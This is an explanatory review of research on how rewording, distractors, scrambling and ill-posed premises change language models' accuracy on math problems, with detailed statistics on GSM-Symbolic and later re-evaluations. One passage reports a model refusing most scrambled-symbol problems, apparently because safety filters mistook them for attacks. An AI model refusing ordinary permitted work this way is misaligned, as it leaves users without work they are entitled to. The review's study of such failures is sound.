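# How unusual mathematical framing affects the reasoning of language models

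## What counts as an unusual mathematical framing, and how failures are measured

The best language models now solve mathematics problems that would take a professional days, but some models fail on problems a schoolchild could do when someone rewords them, adds irrelevant facts, scrambles the words or removes a number. The framing of a mathematical problem is its wording, symbols, layout, definitions and surrounding text. To find out how much framing matters, researchers deliberately change a problem and check whether the model's answer changes. Such a change is called a perturbation, and it is meaning-preserving if it leaves the mathematics and the correct answer unchanged.

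### How a language model works through a problem

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rare word or a few digits. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Two wordings of what a person would call the same problem are different inputs to the model.

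A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. It helps because each written step becomes input for later steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested this on an early model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model solved 20.6% of their test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when they trained it to answer directly. Models of that period also had no way to correct their own errors, so they rarely reached a correct solution after making a mistake.

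Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they can try an approach, check it and drop it. They were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Open-weight models are models whose developers publish the parameters, so that outsiders can run and inspect them.

One of the two problem sets that recur in this research is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems built by Cobbe and colleagues. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% contain an error that invalidates the problem.

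AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is far harder. The Mathematical Association of America runs it for the top scorers in an earlier contest. Its topics include algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (*TeamTR*, 2026). The two exams each year contain 30 problems in total. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999 (*When2Think*, 2026), so a program can mark it by exact match. With only 30 problems, one more or one fewer correct answer changes a model's score for the year by 3.3 percentage points.

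### Five families of framing

Researchers have devised many perturbations, which fit fairly well into five families. One invented problem can illustrate all five: *Mira packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each. She sells 15 candles. How many candles are left?* The answer is 6 × 8 − 15 = 33.

| Family | The candle problem in that form | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed names, numbers or wording | Tomas fills 6 crates with 8 melons apiece, and customers take 15 melons. How many does he still have? | Stays 33 |
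| Added statements | Mira packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each. Her shop is 9 years old, and 10 of the candles are blue. She sells 15 candles. How many candles are left? | Stays 33 |
| Reordered or encoded text | The words of this problem are in reverse order: left? are candles many How candles. 15 sells She each. candles 8 with boxes 6 packs Mira | Stays 33 |
| Redefined symbols or altered conditions | Mira packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each. A customer needs 15 candles, but Mira sells only full boxes, and he buys as few as will do. How many candles are left? | Changes to 32 |
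| Ill-posed problems | Mira packs 6 boxes with candles. She sells 15 candles. How many candles are left? | Withheld: the text does not give enough information |

The melon version keeps the same answer because only the names and phrasing have changed. With 7 crates, the answer would become 41, but the method would stay the same. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test that generates new versions of GSM8K problems from templates, makes changes of this sort. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) criticize such tests in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* because, when a model fails on the new numbers, it is unclear whether the error was in its reasoning or its arithmetic.

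A distractor is text that has no bearing on the correct answer, like the age of Mira's shop. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) distinguishes between irrelevant sentences, padding, and contradictory instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation. All three add text to the prompt without changing the underlying problem.

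Reversing or encoding the text also preserves the meaning, but the model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem. Golikov and colleagues, whose benchmark scrambles AIME problems, therefore state the decoding rule in plain English for nearly every kind of scrambling. They use scripts to check that the rule restores the original text, and a person could apply it with pen and paper. Even so, a failure may come from the decoding rather than the mathematics.

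In the full-boxes version, the customer has to take two boxes, which is 16 candles, so 32 remain. The text looks almost like the original, and a model that follows the familiar routine will answer 33. Redefining a symbol can cause a similar error. If a prompt says that the minus sign means addition and then asks for 6 × 8 − 15, the right answer is 63. A model that answers 33 has used the symbol's usual meaning despite the explicit redefinition, an error called a semantic override.

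An ill-posed problem has a missing premise, a contradiction or no determinate answer. Golsefid tests five kinds: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value that nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise. An example of an impossible premise is a problem that says Mira packed 48 candles and sold 60 of them, then asks how many are left. A good reply points out that this is impossible instead of answering minus 12.

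A program that always printed 33 would pass the renamed, padded and reversed versions of the candle problem and fail the other two. So a good score on meaning-preserving perturbations does not by itself show that a model's answer depends on the question. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also distinguishes changes that preserve a problem's logic from small changes that require a different solution.

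All of this assumes that the perturbation worked as intended. A paraphrase can accidentally drop a condition, and a model may then be marked wrong for correctly answering the changed problem. Golsefid accepts a reworded problem only if it keeps the original numbers and answer and passes two automatic checks that its meaning is unchanged. One tests whether the new text implies the old, and the other uses a language model as a judge. These checks can also err. Golikov and colleagues avoid this weakness by using scripts, but scripts suit only mechanical changes such as reversing the order of words.

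### Wrong answers, incoherent answers and missing answers

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems in their original form and 60 of the same 100 after a perturbation. The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original problems minus the accuracy on the perturbed ones, in percentage points, so here it is 30. (Relative to where it started, the model has lost a third, which is why the phrase "a 30% drop" can mislead.)

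Those 30 points could hide quite different behaviour:

- **A wrong answer.** The model works in an orderly way, takes 6 × 8 for 46 and reports 31.
- **A coherence failure.** The reasoning contradicts itself or the stated problem, or loops without settling. The model finds 33, declares that Mira sold nothing, starts over and finds 33 again.
- **A refusal or a cut-off answer.** The model declines the task, or its text reaches a length limit that the experimenters set.

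These failures sometimes overlap. A model that loops may keep looping until it reaches the limit, so the marking program has only an unfinished text to mark.

Common scoring rules treat different kinds of failure alike. Golikov and colleagues count any output that reaches the token limit (32,000 tokens in their perturbation tests) as a failure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a test of research-level mathematics, likewise gives 0 points for either a wrong answer or no answer.

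The size of an accuracy drop doesn't show why a model failed. In the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, Golikov and colleagues report an average drop across perturbations of 53% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a small open-weight model from Nvidia, and 52% for Anthropic's far larger Claude Opus 4.6. By this measure, the two look equally fragile. But when the researchers reviewed the data, they attributed Claude's drop to its refusal of the vast majority of prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They hypothesize that safety filters mistook scrambled text for an attack.

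Refusing to answer is correct when a problem is ill-posed, so the same refusal can get full marks in one test and none in another. Golsefid uses a language model to grade replies to ill-posed problems. A reply scores 1 if it identifies the impossible premise or requests the missing quantity, and 0.75 if it only expresses doubt. A reply that stays on topic but neither addresses the difficulty nor commits to an answer scores 0.25, and a confident answer scores 0.

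Accuracy can also understate failures. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning, so a solution with the right answer can still contain a coherence failure. Gains can also cancel out losses. If *b* problems out of *n* go from right to wrong under a perturbation and *c* go from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n* points. With 8 lost and 8 gained out of 100, the drop is zero, although the perturbation changed the result on 16 problems.

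Golsefid objects that an accuracy drop shows how much performance fell but not how the model failed. Golsefid proposes applying most perturbations at five levels of severity and finding the collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unperturbed problems. For a model that starts at 90%, this is the first level at which accuracy falls below 72%. The collapse point shows where performance breaks down more precisely than a single average does. It still doesn't show how the model failed, because when the correct answer should stay the same, Golsefid's scoring allows only a match with the correct number or a zero. Someone has to read the outputs to tell a slip from a loop or a refusal.

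### How difficult a problem the best models can solve

Problem difficulty can explain few of the failures of the best models of 2026. FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days. Its top level, Tier 4, has 43 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, solved 38% of an older version of the tier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected collection after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

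OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch AI now considers the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from one another.

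The 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure, and there is some reason for suspicion because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. But in Epoch AI's breakdown for the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro, the model did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see, solving 55% of those and 25% of the ones it could.

There is still a limit to the mathematics that AI systems can do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra resolved 3% of them, and the other systems resolved none. Meanwhile, Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reported that OpenAI has claimed a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award.

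A failure on the candle problem looks strange next to results like these. Quanta Magazine's essayist describes feeling "intellectual whiplash" over a similar contrast. A team from Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on logic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and soon afterwards such models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Song and colleagues add that the collapse is disputed, since a critic argued that the experiment's design unfairly lowered the scores.

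The contrast between near-perfect scores on FrontierMath and failures on reworded word problems is easy to overstate, because the two results usually come from different models. Much of the evidence of failure concerns small open-weight models from 2023 to 2025. A fair comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the problem. Golsefid did this with 100 grade-school problems and four models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, from April 2025. All four did poorly when the premise was impossible, computing an answer when they should have objected. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, because noticing that nobody can sell 60 candles out of 48 takes only grade-school mathematics.

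## Experiments that change names, numbers and wording

The mildest perturbations change only a problem's names, objects or numbers, so that Mira becomes Tomas, the candles become melons, or 6 boxes become 7. A pupil who can solve one version can solve the others, so a drop in a model's accuracy may suggest that it never understood the problem, but doesn't prove it. The best-known experiment of this kind appeared in October 2024. Other researchers have since disputed how much of its accuracy drop was real, and their objections also apply to most of the newer tests.

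### The template method of GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template. For the candle problem, a template would read: *{name} packs {x} boxes with {y} candles each. {name} sells {z} candles. How many candles are left?* The answer is then x × y − z. Each variable has a range of allowed values, and conditions rule out nonsensical problems. In the candle problem, z must not exceed x × y, and in a problem with division, the numbers must divide evenly. A program then fills in the blanks to generate as many versions as the researchers want.

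The team, most of them at Apple, checked automatically that no original value remained in a template and that putting the original values back in gave the original answer. They checked ten random samples per template by hand. After running all the models, they re-read any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

They generated 50 variants of each of 100 problems, which gave them 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, four from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview) and the rest open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every prompt began with the same eight worked examples. Where the software allowed it, the model always took its most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness between runs.

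The drops varied a lot. Microsoft's small Phi-2 fell from 53.0% on the 100 originals to 41.4% on the variants, and Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, while o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the performance of all models drops, but their table has three exceptions, including o1-mini, which rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

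For five pairs of models, that table lists exactly the same variant score for the base model and its instruction-tuned version. The largest drop in the table, 24.4 points for Gemma-7b, and the largest gain, 13.6 points for Llama3-8b, both come from these pairs. A later replication found clearly different scores for the two models in most of the pairs, and in all five the shared figure is closer to the replication's score for the tuned model. The most likely explanation is that the tuned model's result was entered under both names.

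Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. With only the names changed, scores stayed much closer to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered them more and spread them out more, and changing both did the most damage. In a further test they added conditions to the problems, such as a second price cut in a question about the cost of a phone call. Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% on the ordinary variants to 37.5% with two conditions added, while o1-preview scored 94.0%. Those problems are harder, though, so the fall says little about framing. (Their GSM-NoOp test, which adds an irrelevant statement, belongs with the experiments on distractors.)

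GSM-Symbolic hypothesizes that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. It also suggests that some GSM8K test problems leaked into the training data and inflated the original scores. These explanations are easy to confuse, but inflated scores on leaked problems don't show how well a model handles problems it has never seen. Both explanations also assume that the drop in scores is real.

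### When an accuracy drop could be chance

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 original problems correctly and 84 of the 100 perturbed ones. If the perturbation made 10 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, the six-point drop is less clear than it looks, because only those 14 problems give evidence about the direction of the effect. The other 86 came out the same both times.

If the perturbation made no difference to how often the model succeeds, each of those 14 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact paired test (a form of McNemar's test) asks how often 14 fair tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 4:

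- There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely sequences of 14 tosses.
- The number with 10 or more heads is 1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 1,471.
- That is a share of 0.090. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles it to p ≈ 0.18.

So a perturbation with no effect would produce a split like this about 18 times in 100, which is above the usual significance threshold of 5 in 100.

The same six-point drop could have been significant. If the perturbation had broken 6 answers and repaired none, p would be 0.03. If there had been 1,000 problems, with 100 answers broken and 40 repaired, p would be below one in a million. A paper should therefore report the numbers of broken and repaired answers as well as the two percentages. A non-significant result also doesn't show that there was no drop, because with 100 problems a real drop of six points will often fail the test.

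Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test, which they describe in an appendix to the current version of their paper. They treated the 50 scores on the variant sets as the sample and tested whether their average differed from the score on the originals. For most models, they found very strong evidence that it did. Phi-3-mini, for example, scored 85.0% on the originals and averaged 80.7% over the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points between sets. The standard error of that average is about 0.4 points, so the gap of 4.3 points is more than ten standard errors.

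This treats the 85.0% as exact, but that figure comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The gap is a little over one standard error. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the comparison involves two datasets and needs a two-sample test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that under those assumptions their results are not significant.

However, they do not accept the standard tests' assumption that each answer is a draw with some probability of success. In their view, someone who has truly understood a problem gets it right every time, whatever the names. They would instead look at the chance that a model solves a renamed problem given whether it solved the original. For a true reasoner, that chance should be 1 if it solved the original and 0 if it did not. They show that Gemma2-9b does not behave like this. They allow that people also make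 mistakes, but believe that with pen and paper these would be very rare on problems this simple, and they leave the reader to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

This reply has some merit. A model that solves a problem about Mira but fails the same problem about Tomas is behaving oddly, even if its average score doesn't change. But the headline finding was a drop in accuracy, and an inconsistent model could score just as well on the variants as on the originals. Inconsistency alone doesn't indicate pattern-matching either, since a system that reasons but makes occasional slips would also be inconsistent.

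### The statistical re-evaluation of 2026

In the most thorough re-examination, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment on 20 of the 25 models. They left out OpenAI's four models because of cost and access, and Phi-3-small because they could not get it to run.

They start from the fact that the 5,000 answers are not independent evidence, because all 50 variants of a problem, such as the candle problem, share its difficulty. If a template happens to suit a model, the model will do well on all of its variants. Psycholinguists have known a version of the mistake of treating such results as independent since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which a researcher tests a few particular sentences and draws conclusions about language in general.

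The remedy is a mixed-effects logistic model, which Długosz and colleagues fitted separately for each language model. In the notation that statisticians use, it is

Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)

Written out in full, for a question that comes from template *t*:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + uₜ

- **p** is the probability that the language model answers the question correctly. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer, and its logarithm can take any value, which suits a sum like the one on the right.
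- **β₀** is the baseline: the log-odds of a correct answer to an original problem from a template of average difficulty.
- **Variant** is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a generated variant. Its coefficient **β₁** is the quantity in dispute. If β₁ is zero, variants are no harder than originals.
- **uₜ** is the random intercept, written (1 | Id) in the short form. It gives each of the 100 templates its own difficulty, above or below the baseline. The fit assumes that these 100 values follow a bell curve and estimates its width.

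Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, which is easier to interpret. For Phi-2 it was 0.23. If Phi-2 has an 80% chance of solving the original version of a template (odds of 4 to 1), its odds on a variant fall to 0.92 to 1, a chance of about 48%.

To measure the uncertainty of each estimate, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the set of 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the model. They did this 2,000 times. Resampling whole templates kept answers from the same template together. They had first used a quicker method with a single fit, but some of those fits did not converge, and their reviewers asked for further checks. The two methods gave different significance results in roughly 11% of cases, so borderline results here depend partly on the choice of method.

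Before correcting for the number of tests, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference between originals and variants. At a 5% threshold, one model in 20 would be expected to do so by chance even if no real differences existed. After the standard Holm-Bonferroni correction, only Phi-2's difference remained significant.

The other 19 models may also have been affected. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, but even that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to come from chance variation in each model separately. But all 20 models answered the same questions, so a single peculiarity of those questions could have shifted every result in the same direction, and the re-evaluation found such a peculiarity.

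### Larger numbers in the variants

Długosz and colleagues compared all the integers written in digits in the two sets of problems and found that those in the variants tended to be larger. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that for some cutoff, the share of integers below it differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

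Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered the possibility and dismissed it, writing that "overall, the range of numbers does not increase significantly". They had counted the digits in the answers and the intermediate results, and did notice more three-digit numbers in the intermediate results. They said they had to widen the ranges a little to generate enough variants. They also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's working and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

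This small difference compounds over a solution. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the final answer wrong, those rates give 95.7% and 93.4% correct answers, a gap of more than two points. This model's total drop in the re-evaluation was 3.4 points.

To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number-load score, γ, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its integers. For the candle problem, with 6, 8 and 15, it is 0.78 + 0.90 + 1.18 = 2.86. Multiplying all three numbers by ten would add 3, one for each extra digit. They then added the score to the model, shifted so that its average is zero (γc):

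Correct ~ Variant + γc + (1 | Id)

β₁ now compares originals and variants with the same number load. The table lists the eight models whose drop had been significant. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio (p) | Odds ratio with number load controlled (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 (< 0.001) | 0.31 (< 0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
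| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |

The effect was no longer significant in four of the eight cases after controlling for number load. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the shift in numbers accounts for half of the cases, and they argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as reasoning failures.

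The odds ratios suggest a more modest conclusion, that number size is a flaw in the experiment but explains a good part of the drop only in some models, and none of it in others. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved much closer to 1, so larger numbers probably explain much of its drop. For Gemma-2b, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, although this took the p-value across the 5% threshold. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, the effect became slightly stronger.

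### The effect of the prompt format

The eight worked examples at the start of each prompt also frame the problem. Długosz and colleagues rewrote their solutions in four ways and retested the eight models. One version only rephrased the solutions. Another put them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two, one with such headings and one without, had the model write a short Python function so that a computer did the arithmetic.

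Five of the eight models showed no significant effect in any of the four formats.

Phi-2's score still fell sharply in both prose formats (from 63.0% to 46.0% under headings). When it wrote code, its score went from 63.0% to 66.6% in the plain version and from 66.0% to 63.8% in the other, with no significant drop in either. Evidently, it could set up the new problems but made mistakes when it had to calculate.

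Gemma-2-9b solved 61.1% of the variants with the original prompt and 71.2% with the headings, while its score on the originals rose only from 69.0% to 72.0%. The 10.1 points it gained on the variants from the new prompt exceeded the 7.9 points it had lost when the problems were changed. The original paper explained all the models' results by patterns learned in training. Długosz and colleagues find no better explanation for only two of them, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral.

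The effect can vanish because a model does much worse on the originals. Llama-3-8B's score on them fell from 55.0% to 21.0% with the rephrased examples and to 16.0% with the headings, and many of its answers were empty, which left little accuracy for the variants to reduce.

The outputs were mostly wrong answers, with an occasional incoherent one. One question concerned a car hired from 3 PM to 9 PM, with one hour free and five paid. The first paid hour cost $13 and later hours cost twice as much. Phi-2 doubled the price again for each hour, continued past the fortieth hour, and calculated 6,656 × 2 as 131,112. On another question, Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted in the wrong order, and incorrectly reported an error in the problem statement.

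The re-evaluation also measures consistency by counting how many of the 100 templates each model got either all right or all wrong across the original and its 50 variants. The count was 56 for Gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model tested, and 16 for Phi-2. Even Gemma-2-27b-it falls well short of the consistency that Mirzadeh's team expects of a true reasoner, although the variants changed numbers as well as names. This part of the team's argument holds up better statistically than the accuracy drop does.

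All 20 models have under 30 billion parameters and were already old in 2026, and Długosz and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to the best current systems. Their number-load score ignores fractions, decimals and awkward operations such as carrying. They cannot rule out that some models are just very sensitive to formatting. They infer explanations such as Phi-2's weak arithmetic from scores alone, without examining the model's internals. Their replication's raw scores also differed from the original paper's by up to 22 points on the same 100 original problems. The doubled entries in the original table probably explain part of the gap, and later model versions or small differences in the prompts may also contribute.

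### Rewording that keeps the numbers

Some studies avoid the number problem by leaving the numbers unchanged. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) did this in *MathRobust-LV* with 130 competition problems at roughly high-school level, half from MATH, a widely used collection, and half from a website of past contests. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each problem with a new story and new variable names but the same quantities, then checked the results by hand. This gave four versions of each problem, 520 in all. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2025) took a similar approach with harder problems, renaming the variables in questions from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

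Of the 34 models that Kirtane and colleagues tested, 28 did worse on the rewritten problems. A selection:

| Model | Originals (%) | Rewritten (%) | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
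| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | −0.2 |

The smallest models' scores generally fell the most, but Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of all, gained three points from a low starting score. The scores of the strongest 2025 models barely changed.

Kirtane and colleagues report no significance test. Each original problem is worth 0.8 points, so Claude Opus's drop is about four problems. They also ran the open-weight models with some randomness, so part of any change in those models' scores is random variation between runs.

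Claude Opus's score fell by 0.4 points on the MATH half of the test, where it scored over 93%, and by about 6 points on the website half, where it scored 57%. Most of the other models in the table show the same pattern. If leaked test problems were the main cause, the larger drop should appear on the well-known MATH collection. The results fit better with the explanation that rewording mostly affects problems near the limit of what a model can do.

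The larger worry is that the rewritten problems may not have the same answers. The example in Kirtane and colleagues' paper does not appear to have the same answer as the original. In the original, one dog walker has 16 dogs and another has 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether the first took on 4x new dogs or took over x of the second's dogs. This gives (16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x), so x = 5.

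In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio is of her first editions to his signed copies. If Bob gives Alice y of his signed copies, she still has 16 first editions. The equation becomes (16 + 4y) / 12 = 16 / (12 − y), so y = 8. The official answer is still 5, so a model that read the question literally would be marked wrong.

This flawed rewrite may be an isolated error. But GPT-5's drop of 0.8 points amounts to four of the 520 rewritten problems, so four such errors could explain all of it. Flawed rewrites are a much less likely explanation for the small models' drops of around ten points.

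### Written reasoning compared with code

If some models fail on new numbers because they calculate badly, they should do better when a program does the calculations. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, using 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, each paired with its original. The model attempted every problem in three ways: with an ordinary chain of thought, by writing a single Python program, and by writing code one step at a time, seeing each result before continuing.

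| Method | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Broken | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 | 14 |
| Code step by step | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 | 11 |

Written reasoning had the smallest drop, 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 for step-by-step code and 1.7 for a single program. Kutakh had expected the single program to drop the least. The likely explanation is that Haiku 4.5 no longer needs code to help with grade-school arithmetic, while a program that sets up the problem wrongly will still run and return a number.

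The differences between the three methods were not significant (p = 0.096), but this comparison does not test the drop itself. With chain of thought, 18 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.01 for that change, so the 1.3-point drop appears to be real.

But the exact test assumes independent pairs, and these aren't independent because the 1,000 variants come from only 100 templates. Each original appears about ten times, so a single template can strongly affect the result. The step-by-step method got one problem, about writing letters to pen pals, wrong in all eight of its original copies and right in five of the eight variants. Those five are nearly half of the method's 11 repairs. A random intercept for each template, as in the re-evaluation, would have accounted for this dependence.

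Some answers counted as failures may reflect mistakes in the official answers rather than in the model's reasoning. All three methods were consistently marked wrong on one problem, in which Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 flowers and each new one costs $6. The model answered about $162. If each flower takes up 2.5 feet, there is room for 44, so she buys 27 for $162. The official answer, $342, comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which leaves no space for the flowers themselves. Kutakh reads the case as a misunderstanding by the model, though the paper suggests trying such problems on people. When accuracy is above 95%, a few questions like this make up a noticeable share of the errors.

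GSM-Symbolic had been public for some months before Haiku 4.5's training data ended in February 2025, so the model may have seen the variants as well as the originals.

### Perturbations of graded strength

These experiments apply each perturbation at a single strength, except for the conditions that GSM-Symbolic added one at a time. Golsefid's study of August 2026 perturbs the 100 GSM-Symbolic seed problems in seven ways, at five levels each, for a total of 4,473 test questions. Three of the perturbations change the surface of the text: paraphrase, noise such as misspellings, and changes of layout. The other four are irrelevant sentences, padding, contradictory instructions and ill-posed problems.

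For the surface families, the level depends on how much of the text changed, measured as 1 − 2M / T, where M is the number of characters that match between the old and new versions and T is their combined length. If a researcher requests a level-3 paraphrase but gets only a level-2 change, the question counts as level 2.

The same measure is used to calculate a score called stability, which weights each question by how much its text has changed. If a model gets a lightly changed question (0.1) right and a heavily changed one (0.6) wrong, its accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1 / 0.7, or 14%. A stability well below the accuracy means that the failures are concentrated among the most heavily changed questions. Because the measure only counts characters, a long but harmless rewording can score higher than one awkward word that makes the sentence hard to follow.

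Golsefid tested four models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open-weight Phi-4-mini. All of them lost some accuracy under perturbation, but the stronger ones still did well when the changes involved paraphrase, noise or layout. GPT-4o-mini did poorly when the prompt contained extra material, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the same material well. Under conflicting instructions, all four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy.

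This result fits with the small drops that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed on reworded competition problems, but it is less independent of the earlier work than it looks. GSM-Symbolic, its re-evaluation, the comparison with code and the graded test all start from the same 100 grade-school problems, so a quirk in one problem, such as Pat's flower bed, can turn up in all four.

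## Experiments that add irrelevant or misleading statements

Textbook word problems usually contain only the facts needed to solve them, but everyday questions often include irrelevant ones. To test whether models can ignore irrelevant facts, some researchers choose the extra text in advance and give every model the same altered problems. Others run a program that keeps trying new text until a model answers incorrectly. This search finds failures that ordinary users might rarely encounter, so its results may overstate how often models fail in everyday use.

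### The kiwi problem and GSM-NoOp

The best-known set of fixed distractors is GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024 alongside the template variants of GSM-Symbolic. To the templates, they added statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing.) In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The model has to work out how many kiwis he has.

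The five small kiwis still count toward the total, so the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185.

| Model | Ordinary variants (%) | With the added statement (%) | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
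| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The paper reports a drop of up to 65%, which matches the fall in scores from the original GSM8K problems. The table measures the drop from the ordinary variants instead, to exclude the effect of changed names and numbers. Drops of 30 to 60 points are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 templates. But the scores are outdated, since they come from 2024 and o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models.

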